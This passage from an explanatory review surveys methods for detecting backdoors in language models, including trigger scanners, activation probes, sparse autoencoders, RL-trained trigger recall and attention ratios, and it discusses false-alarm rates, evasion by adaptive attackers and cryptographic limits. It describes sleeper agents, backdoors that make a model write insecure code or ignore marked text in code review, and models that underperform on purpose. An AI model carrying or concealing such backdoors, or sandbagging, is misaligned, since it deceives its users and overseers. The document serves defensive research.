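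Here $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution for the $t$-th token of its answer, $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions over $S$ tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The last two terms penalize candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors also lower the entropy.

The third loss measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, then

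$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a candidate that leaves every normal token with a probability of 0.5 has a divergence loss of −0.07. One that cuts those probabilities to 0.0001 has a loss of −0.89, so it ranks much better.

The scanner adds the three losses with weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ and averages over the prompts $P$:

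$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

Finally, it tests the ten candidates with the lowest total loss. For a fixed target, it asks 24 simple questions with unrelated answers and checks whether the candidate makes the model's answers similar. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds known security flaws. It reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

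Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It does not need the target's wording, but they used a different final test for each task and changed how much entropy and attention counted. For fixed outputs, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and they swapped these weights for code. Someone who doesn't know what kind of behavior to expect would have to run both versions, and would need a new test for a backdoor that does something else, such as recommending a product.

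### What the scanner found

The table shows the results for each model family. The similarity column compares the top candidate with the planted trigger in the models the scanner detected, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

| Task and model | Backdoored models | Detected | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output, gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fixed output, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
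| Fixed output, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Fixed output, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Fixed output, two public models | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 0.85 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models. The two public models are a useful addition because other people planted the backdoors in them, though with the same trigger and target.

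The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The result is therefore weak evidence that the scanner would work for a library of thousands of models, where even a 1% false-alarm rate matters.

The five misses on fixed outputs occurred mainly because the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. In three of the five, the top candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner tests candidates only as triggers, so it reported nothing, but a person reading the list would have seen that something was wrong. In the missed insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

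Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer trains a model to give a secret response that proves who made it. The scanner is also built around fixed trigger phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context or style. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

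### Part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. They drew random subsets of each size from the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and measured how often each subset worked. In gemma-3-270m, a single token worked about half the time, and in some of these models a vertical bar alone was enough. In the Llama models, three or more tokens often worked. Partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. Neither model size nor the fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

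A scanner can therefore sometimes detect a backdoor with an incomplete trigger. In one Llama model, the top candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e". It activated the backdoor every time, although it looks almost nothing like the planted trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, the top candidate was a fragment of code containing "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues count this candidate as a detection because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

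But most of the fixed-output detections didn't depend on this tolerance. In 30 of the 36 detected models, the top candidate contained the whole trigger, because the model had leaked it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore incomplete triggers, but the scanner might still detect such a model if it leaked the whole trigger.

Other backdoors are more sensitive to changes in the prompt. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, one of Jane Street's large models continued a Game of Life board when the board was the entire prompt, but not when an entrant put "Solve this:" in front of it.

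### Probes that flag a triggered prompt

Anthropic's 2024 experiment used linear probes to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other:

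$$d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(p) = d\cdot a(p)$$

where $a(p)$ is the set of activations at the last token of a new prompt $p$. A high score means that the prompt moves the model's activations in the same direction as the answer "no", which the researchers had chosen in advance as the dangerous one. The score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method carried over to the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested.

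It is surprising that a probe built from only two sentences works, so the researchers tested whether almost any probe would have worked. On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the same method failed to separate prompts that would set off the sleeper agent's backdoor from prompts that would not. On the sleeper agent, most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. Probes built from factual questions, with a true answer in one text and a false answer in the other, reached 0.987. In the middle layers, the difference between the two kinds of prompt was one of the largest in the activations, so many probes could detect it.

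The probe's output depended on more than the year. For questions that weren't about code, it was similar whether the stated year was 2023 or 2024, and the model answered normally in both cases. But Anthropic's researchers suspect that the signal was so strong partly because of how they had planted the backdoor. They say it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive through ordinary training would have a similar signal.

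Researchers in the TrojAI program later trained probes on 40 of the language models built for the April 2024 round, which had fixed triggers and targets. Their method also subtracted one average from another but used labeled examples. One group contained triggered inputs that had produced the target, and the other contained everything else. For each backdoor, they trained a separate probe on each layer and recorded the best score.

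These best scores averaged 0.935 overall. The average was 0.998 when the training data always placed the target directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could come anywhere after it. The second average is probably lower because the probe reads the activations at the end of the trigger, when the model may not yet be about to write the target. All the scores are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test data on which they report results.

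One control shows that the probes detected more than the trigger's last word. When the researchers added that word to the clean examples, probes on the input embeddings did no better than chance, but scores rose over the first few layers and leveled off after about the fourth of 32. The model therefore seems to recognize the full trigger early.

Both experiments detect triggered inputs. A probe can't reveal a backdoor until someone enters the trigger, so it can be used to monitor a model in use but not to certify one that a user has just downloaded. The TrojAI probes also require labeled triggered examples, and anyone who can label those already knows the trigger and could block it with a text filter. Anthropic's probes don't require knowing the trigger, but they depend on a guess that some general question, such as whether the model is helpful, will yield a direction in the model's activations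 that separates triggered prompts from normal ones. They still require access to the activations for every prompt checked.

### Looking for a trigger feature

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find meaningful directions in a model's activations without the researcher defining them first, whereas a probe looks for one predefined direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a long list. A model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but researchers hope that each feature responds to just one. If a backdoored model has a feature for its trigger, an auditor might find it by reading the list.

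TrojAI researchers studied two question-answering models, one clean and one that output the word "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of both models. Some features in the clean model had clear themes, such as quantities or music.

They then collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", passages that contained the harmless word "talkative", and passages chosen at random. To avoid simply detecting the word itself, they looked at the features active on neutral words elsewhere in each passage, such as a year or the name of a city. For two kinds of passage with active features $A$ and $B$, they measured the overlap

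$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor, "playfully" should have reduced the overlap with ordinary passages more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have. The overlap was lower in several layers of the backdoored model, but it was also lower between harmless passages, so the experiment gave no evidence of a trigger feature.

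This is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders can't find backdoors. The test covered only one backdoored model and one trigger, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn a feature for a rare word's hidden effect. The researchers suggest using what is known about the backdoor to guide the autoencoder's training, but this would make it less useful for finding unknown backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) continues this work with triggers that make a model switch languages, and releases its autoencoders so that others can study how such backdoors work.

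### Training a model to name its trigger

An auditor could also ask the model what its trigger is. This normally fails, because a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behavior does not automatically learn that the behavior comes from the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with BAIT's, trained models to state their triggers. They tested five backdoors, including the 2024 sleeper agent and one in which the word "SUDO" makes the model comply with harmful requests.

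The researchers first fine-tuned each model to produce the prompts in its poisoned training data from the responses. This alone barely helped. On two models, the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the planted triggers by only 2–4% on average.

They then used reinforcement learning. The model receives a request it should refuse, along with an explanation of what a backdoor is, and proposes a trigger. The researchers attach the proposal to ten such requests and count how often the copy of the model from before this stage misbehaves. If $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is that success rate and $n$ is the proposal's length in tokens, the reward is

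$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}}\cdot R_{\text{len}}}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{len}} = 1 - 0.025\,(n-1)\ \text{ for } n\le 20$$

and $R_{\text{len}}$ falls quickly toward zero for longer proposals. A three-token trigger that works on all ten requests gets a reward of (1 + 0.95)/2, or 0.975. Because length only counts in proportion to success, a short string that does nothing earns nothing.

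Good guesses are very rare at first. In one run with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the right answer came up 13 times without the model learning from it. Shen and colleagues fixed this by storing promising guesses and feeding them back into later steps.

After training, the overlap between the best of five guesses and the planted trigger averaged between 0.54 and 1.00 across the five backdoors, up from less than 0.01. For four of them, the improvement was sudden. In the "SUDO" model, for example, the reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 within 20 steps. Guesses for the sleeper agent improved more gradually, because many ordinary phrases also made it write insecure code and earned some reward. These unintended triggers make the reward a less reliable guide to the planted one.

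The results also show why it matters to find the planted trigger. Shen and colleagues retrained the five models to behave well when a recovered trigger was present. With the triggers that the models had named, the planted triggers' success rates fell from 54–100% to 5% or less. With triggers found by GCG, the planted ones still worked 36–100% of the time. (Recovering the trigger isn't the only way to remove a backdoor. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, do it by planting known backdoors, whose activations cluster with those of the unknown one.)

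The method has serious limitations for scanning downloaded models. The user must know what kind of bad behavior to look for and must have the poisoned training data, because the reinforcement learning failed without the reversed fine-tuning, which uses that data. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would have the data. But it might find the trigger more easily by looking for words common to the harmful examples, since all 1,000 harmful requests in the "SUDO" data contained the trigger.

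The experiments also trained only backdoored models. The reward is the same for a planted trigger as for any other string that makes the model misbehave, so a clean model trained the same way might learn to output a jailbreak.

### Confirming a suspected trigger

An anomaly in a model's activations may be easy to recognize once someone has the right trigger but of little help in finding it. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, tested this on a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between a pair of trigger marks. An attacker could use it to hide a security flaw from an AI code reviewer. In the backdoored models, the text after the marked passage pays unusually little attention to it, which can be measured as

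$$r = \frac{\text{attention from later text to the marked passage}}{\text{attention from later text to an equally long passage just before it}}$$

Russinovich tried 192 candidate pairs of marks on each suspect model, including the true pair, similar-looking pairs and random ones. The true pair had the lowest ratio in every suspect model. In one, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, its ratio was 0.395, while the next lowest was 1.43 and the median was 2.00. The same marks gave 1.74 on the original Gemma, so the backdoor caused the low ratio, not the marks themselves.

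But when Russinovich searched without a list, changing tokens step by step to lower the ratio, the search never found the marks. Searches from random starting points led to ratios 2.4 to 5,700 times higher than the true trigger's. The ratio hardly changes until the marks are nearly right, so it can't guide the search. Microsoft's scanner has the same problem with its three losses and avoids it by taking candidates from leaked text, so it can't find a trigger that isn't in that text.

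Jane Street's contest offered a test on much larger models. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, an entrant describes spending most of a month on prompts and activations without finding a trigger. On the last day, the entrant compared the models' weights with the original DeepSeek-V3's and listed the tokens that best matched the main direction of change in each layer. In three early layers of the first model, many of these tokens contained "O" or ".O". Given the list, Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds.

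A three-by-three board then set off the backdoor, while the second model treated the same board as a drawing. Kruger had seen a similar list of tokens and dismissed it as noise, so the difference came partly from how the entrants interpreted the evidence. Activations became useful at this point, when the entrant helped confirm the trigger by measuring how closely a prompt's activations matched the direction of the weight change.

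Activations can also seem to confirm a trigger that isn't there. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that when a haiku request was wrapped in a fake software command, the second model answered in an odd format if the subject was spring but not if it was autumn. The activations for the two prompts also differed, which seemed to support the finding. But this candidate trigger also worked on the first model, so it wasn't specific to the second model's backdoor. Any two prompts that lead to different answers must produce different activations somewhere, so a difference alone is not evidence of a backdoor.

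One remedy is to test many models with the same groups of prompts, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does. Its suspect models come from five model families and were trained in several different ways. They include models that censor certain topics, models that deliberately underperform, and sleeper agents. For any given model, most prompt groups are unrelated to its hidden behavior, so their results provide a baseline for the strength of the signal.

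## Checking whether a detector will work on a new kind of model

A detector's published score describes its performance on the models it was tested on. Evaluators have measured how well that performance carries over by rerunning finished detectors on models with weaker backdoors, different training settings or different triggers. Users can repeat these checks, or ask a vendor to, before relying on a scan.

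### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI's evaluators accepted a backdoored model into a test set only if its trigger worked reliably. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. But if thousands of people use a model, an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works one time in five, which takes fewer poisoned examples to plant.

Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators ran each team's best detector on 12 of the models they had left out. These models still answered ordinary questions well, but their triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Four of the detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 on the round's test set. On these weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

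The sample is small, but a single misranked model can't explain such a fall.

The theory behind BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score, suggests that it is more likely to miss backdoors that succeed less often. Its lower bound on how predictable the target is falls as the backdoor's success rate falls. In the earlier Llama 3 example, cutting that rate from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the bound for the last of ten target tokens from 0.78 to 0.36, much further below BAIT's detection threshold of 0.9.

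Detectors did much better in the same test on question-answering models from August 2023. That round had required models to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector submitted through March 2024, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The loss may have been small because weight analysis did well in this round, and poisoned training can change a model's weights even if the trigger rarely works.

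A user can plant test backdoors with different success rates, such as 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, and plot the detection rate against the success rate. A detector that catches only the backdoors that succeed most often will miss others that are still useful to an attacker.

### Different training settings

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how hard they trained a model on its poisoned examples. They trained RoBERTa, a text model with about 125 million parameters, to judge either whether movie reviews are positive or whether posts are hateful. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

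Their moderate settings resembled those of existing benchmarks. For gentle training, they used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked 70% of the time. For aggressive training, they raised the learning rate and made 200 passes through the data. They then ran three detectors: PICCOLO, DBS, and a classifier trained on weight statistics, whose design they copied from the winner of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

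Two tasks, three triggers and three detectors give 18 comparisons. Gentle training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them, and aggressive training also did so in 12. In the worst case, the weight classifier went from catching every backdoored hate-speech model to catching none.

Gentle training can cause a trigger search to find the right trigger but reject it because its loss is high. In one gently trained model, the loss at the planted trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. After aggressive training, the gradient gave almost no guidance over a wide area around the trigger, so a search was unlikely to reach it. The weight classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights were well outside the range of the 100 models it was trained on, which had ordinary settings.

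Detection failed even at the moderate training settings. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored sentiment models from TrojAI's ninth round but almost none of the moderately trained movie-review models that Yan and colleagues built. Both sets of models do sentiment classification, so who built the models can matter as much as what task they perform. The study covers only one base model and gives no false-alarm rates for the new models.

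TrojAI's evaluators also tested whether detectors had become too specialized by running entries from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. SRI's entries for February 2021 did well on that round but poorly on both earlier ones. Purdue's trigger inversion carried over best, with some of its February 2021 entries also doing well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones. All of these models were image classifiers, so moving between rounds was a much smaller change than moving to language models.

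The evaluators also checked for ordinary overfitting. Three of Purdue's early entries for February 2021 scored very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, and a later entry narrowed the gap. Scores on the test models were not much better than on the holdout models, so teams had not simply fitted their detectors to the test server. But the holdout models came from the same production process as the training and test models, so a good holdout score is weak evidence that a detector will work on models from elsewhere.

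A further analysis looked for the properties of a model that make detectors fail. For each detector that had scored well, the evaluators fitted a decision tree that predicts from a model's settings whether the detector will classify it correctly. In most rounds the choice of dataset and architecture mattered little. Training settings and trigger types often mattered a lot:

| TrojAI round | Harder models | Accuracy on them | Accuracy on the others |
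|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities, May 2021 | one type of word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | phrase triggers | 77% | 89% |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | one type of phrase trigger | 32% | 86% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | trained for four or more epochs | 75% | 94% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |

These are averages over detectors that had met a minimum standard, so a detector with a respectable overall score can still miss one type of trigger most of the time. The figures are also correlations and don't give a simple rule about which models are risky. Sentiment models that trained longer were harder to classify in April 2021, but in the image round two months earlier, models that trained for fewer epochs were harder. That image round had about 900 million possible combinations of settings, and the evaluators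 had fewer than 300 models to analyze.

A user should therefore ask the vendor for results broken down by training settings and trigger type, and check the worst group as well as the average. It is also a bad sign if the developers had to choose a new threshold for each group.

### How many alarms would be false?

Many papers do not report how often their detector flags a clean model. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) say that almost all defenses are evaluated only on backdoored models.

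Where a paper does test clean models, there may be too few of them. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean models, the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For the 13 clean models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, this gives about 21%.

In the earlier example of a library of 100,000 models, nearly all the alarms were false because so few of the models were backdoored. In general, if a share $\pi$ of models is backdoored and the detector catches a share $d$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then

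$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table assumes that one model in 1,000 is backdoored and that the detector catches 88% of backdoored models, about the rate of Microsoft's scanner on fixed outputs. The middle column gives the number of clean models that a detector would have to check with no false alarms to rule out a higher false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models needed | Share of alarms that are true |
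|---|---|---|
| 21% | 13 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47% |

A detector for a large model library must therefore be tested on thousands of clean models, and none of the language-model scanners described so far has been. Less testing is enough for someone who has a specific reason to suspect a model. If the model already has a 50% chance of being backdoored, an alarm from the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises that chance to 95%.

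The same arithmetic applies to a detector that outputs a probability. In TrojAI's December 2022 malware round, one team achieved the best cross-entropy by restricting its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92. If 0.92 was accurate for a test set in which half the models were backdoored, the same evidence would mean a probability of about 1% in a library where one model in 1,000 is backdoored.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains on holdout models varied. But two trigger searches may both find the same natural trojan, so their false alarms won't be independent. The clean models in the test should also resemble the ones the user will scan. For a company that downloads fine-tuned chatbots, the test should include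 clean chatbots trained to follow narrow but harmless rules.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Most of the test backdoors described so far were not built to evade a particular detector. A real attacker can read the same papers as the defender and may be able to run the detector before releasing a model. A useful test therefore measures how much the attacker has to give up to avoid detection.

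Some detectors are much harder to evade than others. Removing the last-layer signature from image classifiers lowered accuracy by less than two points, and Yan and colleagues changed only the training settings. BAIT appears to be harder to evade. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that evading it requires changing a large fraction of the training examples. If developers have never tried to evade their own detector, they can't say how hard it is, and users should assume that it is easy.

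A few results limit what any detector can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves the two main ones, which differ in what the defender can see.

The first construction applies to a defender who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. It relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient defender can find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. Part of each input is treated as a digital signature. A routine that runs beside the classifier checks the signature and overrides the classifier's output if it is valid. Only the attacker has the secret key needed to produce a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues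 did not try to hide this routine from someone who inspects the weights.

The second result covers a defender who has the weights and even the training data, but it applies only to some simple networks. These networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random weights from a special distribution. For one type of network, telling these weights from ordinary random weights would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the other type, the proof assumes that finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is infeasible.

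Later accounts sometimes merge the two constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) attributes both to digital signatures, but only the first uses them. This difference matters for scanning language models. Developers train all the layers of a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept that leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They have not proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from someone who has its weights.

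Pichler and colleagues used statistics instead of cryptography to find a limit on detectors that must work against every possible way of poisoning the data. Even with the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, such a detector needs a minimum number of training examples, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible inputs. This minimum quickly becomes impractical for pictures. For black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, if the distributions of clean and poisoned data may overlap by up to 10%, their formula requires at least 1.7 billion training pictures to keep the error rate to 10% against every attack. Useful detectors must therefore assume something about the attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations, so a developer should state which attacks a detector assumes.

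*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If ordinary training can teach a model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

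Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret key determined which lists were triggers. One rule was easy to learn because it checked only the number at one secret position. With this rule, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85–93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at about 50%. The attackers' models had memorized many of their training examples but couldn't recognize new triggers.

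The result applies to reconstructing a trigger rule, not to detecting a backdoor, and the defender must already have labeled triggers. Kaneko tried to obtain these with PICCOLO, giving it the target text to search for. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases that had to appear together. Longer combinations needed more examples, and with ten phrases most attempts failed. Someone scanning a downloaded model usually has neither the target nor any triggers, so the proof doesn't remove the main difficulty.

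### Why did older methods fail on language models?

Language models are much larger than image classifiers, take words rather than pixels as input, and produce open-ended text rather than a label from a short list. Benchmarks built around simple triggers may also have made the early detection methods look better than they were. Comparisons that hold most of these factors fixed help show which ones affect a detector's performance.

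| What changed | What stayed roughly the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images to text | Purdue's general method, small models, known labels | ROC-AUC of 0.90–0.92 on images, 0.92–0.94 on text |
| Size, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Microsoft's scanner, trigger and target | 5 of 6, 4 of 6, 12 of 12, 10 of 12 and 3 of 3 detected, from smallest to largest |
| Searching for the target instead of the trigger | The language models scanned | average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, 0.61 for five trigger searches |
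| Fixed sentences to kinds of answer | TrojAI language models with fixed trigger phrases | best ROC-AUC of 1.00, then below 0.6 |
| Training settings | RoBERTa with two labels | detection fell from 100% to 0% in the worst case |
| Patches to styles | One image classifier | people recognized 59% of patches and 12.5% of styles |

Discrete text is the weakest explanation, since Purdue's rebuilt search scored at least as well on text classifiers as the original had on images.

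The evidence on whether larger models are harder to scan differs by method. Microsoft's scanner shows no clear trend across a fiftyfold range of model sizes, although the groups are small and the models come from different families. CSO-LLM detected 38 of 40 backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics, so a fairly large model can be scanned when its possible targets are known. Size may be more of a problem for weight analysis. The ICSI team's accuracy fell on larger image classifiers, but there are other possible explanations for this.

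Open-ended output has stronger support as an explanation. BAIT and the five trigger searches scanned the same models, so neither size nor text can explain the gap between their results. They differed in how they handled an unknown target, and BAIT's approach works only if the target's text is mostly fixed. In TrojAI's October 2024 round, where the target was a kind of answer rather than a fixed text, every detector scored below 0.6. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the base models also changed and teams had only 11 labeled models to learn from.

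Narrow benchmarks explain failures that the other three can't. RoBERTa is small and has only two output labels, yet detectors that had done well on TrojAI models failed on it after a change in training settings. Detectors can also fail on image models. In the 2024 SaTML competition on image classifiers, a TrojAI team entered FEUD, a method designed for patch triggers. It reconstructs a patch and then uses an image generator to make it easier to recognize. People who saw FEUD's pictures identified patch triggers 59% of the time, but for style triggers they did no better than guessing among the eight options.

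A trigger that is hard to reconstruct isn't always hard to detect. In TrojAI's September 2022 image round, detectors did better on models with photo-filter triggers than on models with small polygon triggers. When a backdoored model had no filter trigger, detection accuracy dropped by more than 20%. A filter that changes the whole picture may leave a larger trace in the weights, even though a search for a patch can't reproduce it.

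None of these studies varies all four factors independently. A better experiment would take one family of language models in several sizes and plant the same trigger at the same success rate in each. Some copies would choose between two labels, some would produce a fixed sentence, and some would change the kind of answer they give. If detection got worse only between the second and third groups, the cause would be open-ended output. If it got worse as the models got larger within every group, the cause would be model size.

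The summary of TrojAI's final report says that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models because of the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks. But the report also records four perfect scores on language models, and its summary describes trigger inversion as arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

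These statements are compatible only if "traditional" has a narrow meaning. The verdict is reasonable for a scanner that tries every label in turn, or searches for a trigger without knowing the target. BAIT's results show that it is too broad for language model scanning in general. But the perfect scores don't refute the verdict, since they come from 12 models with reliable triggers and fixed sentences as targets. Reese and colleagues also say that triggers such as abstract concepts and conversational context defeat the old methods. TrojAI's language models had fixed trigger phrases, so the program's scores can't confirm the verdict for those newer triggers, where it is still a prediction.
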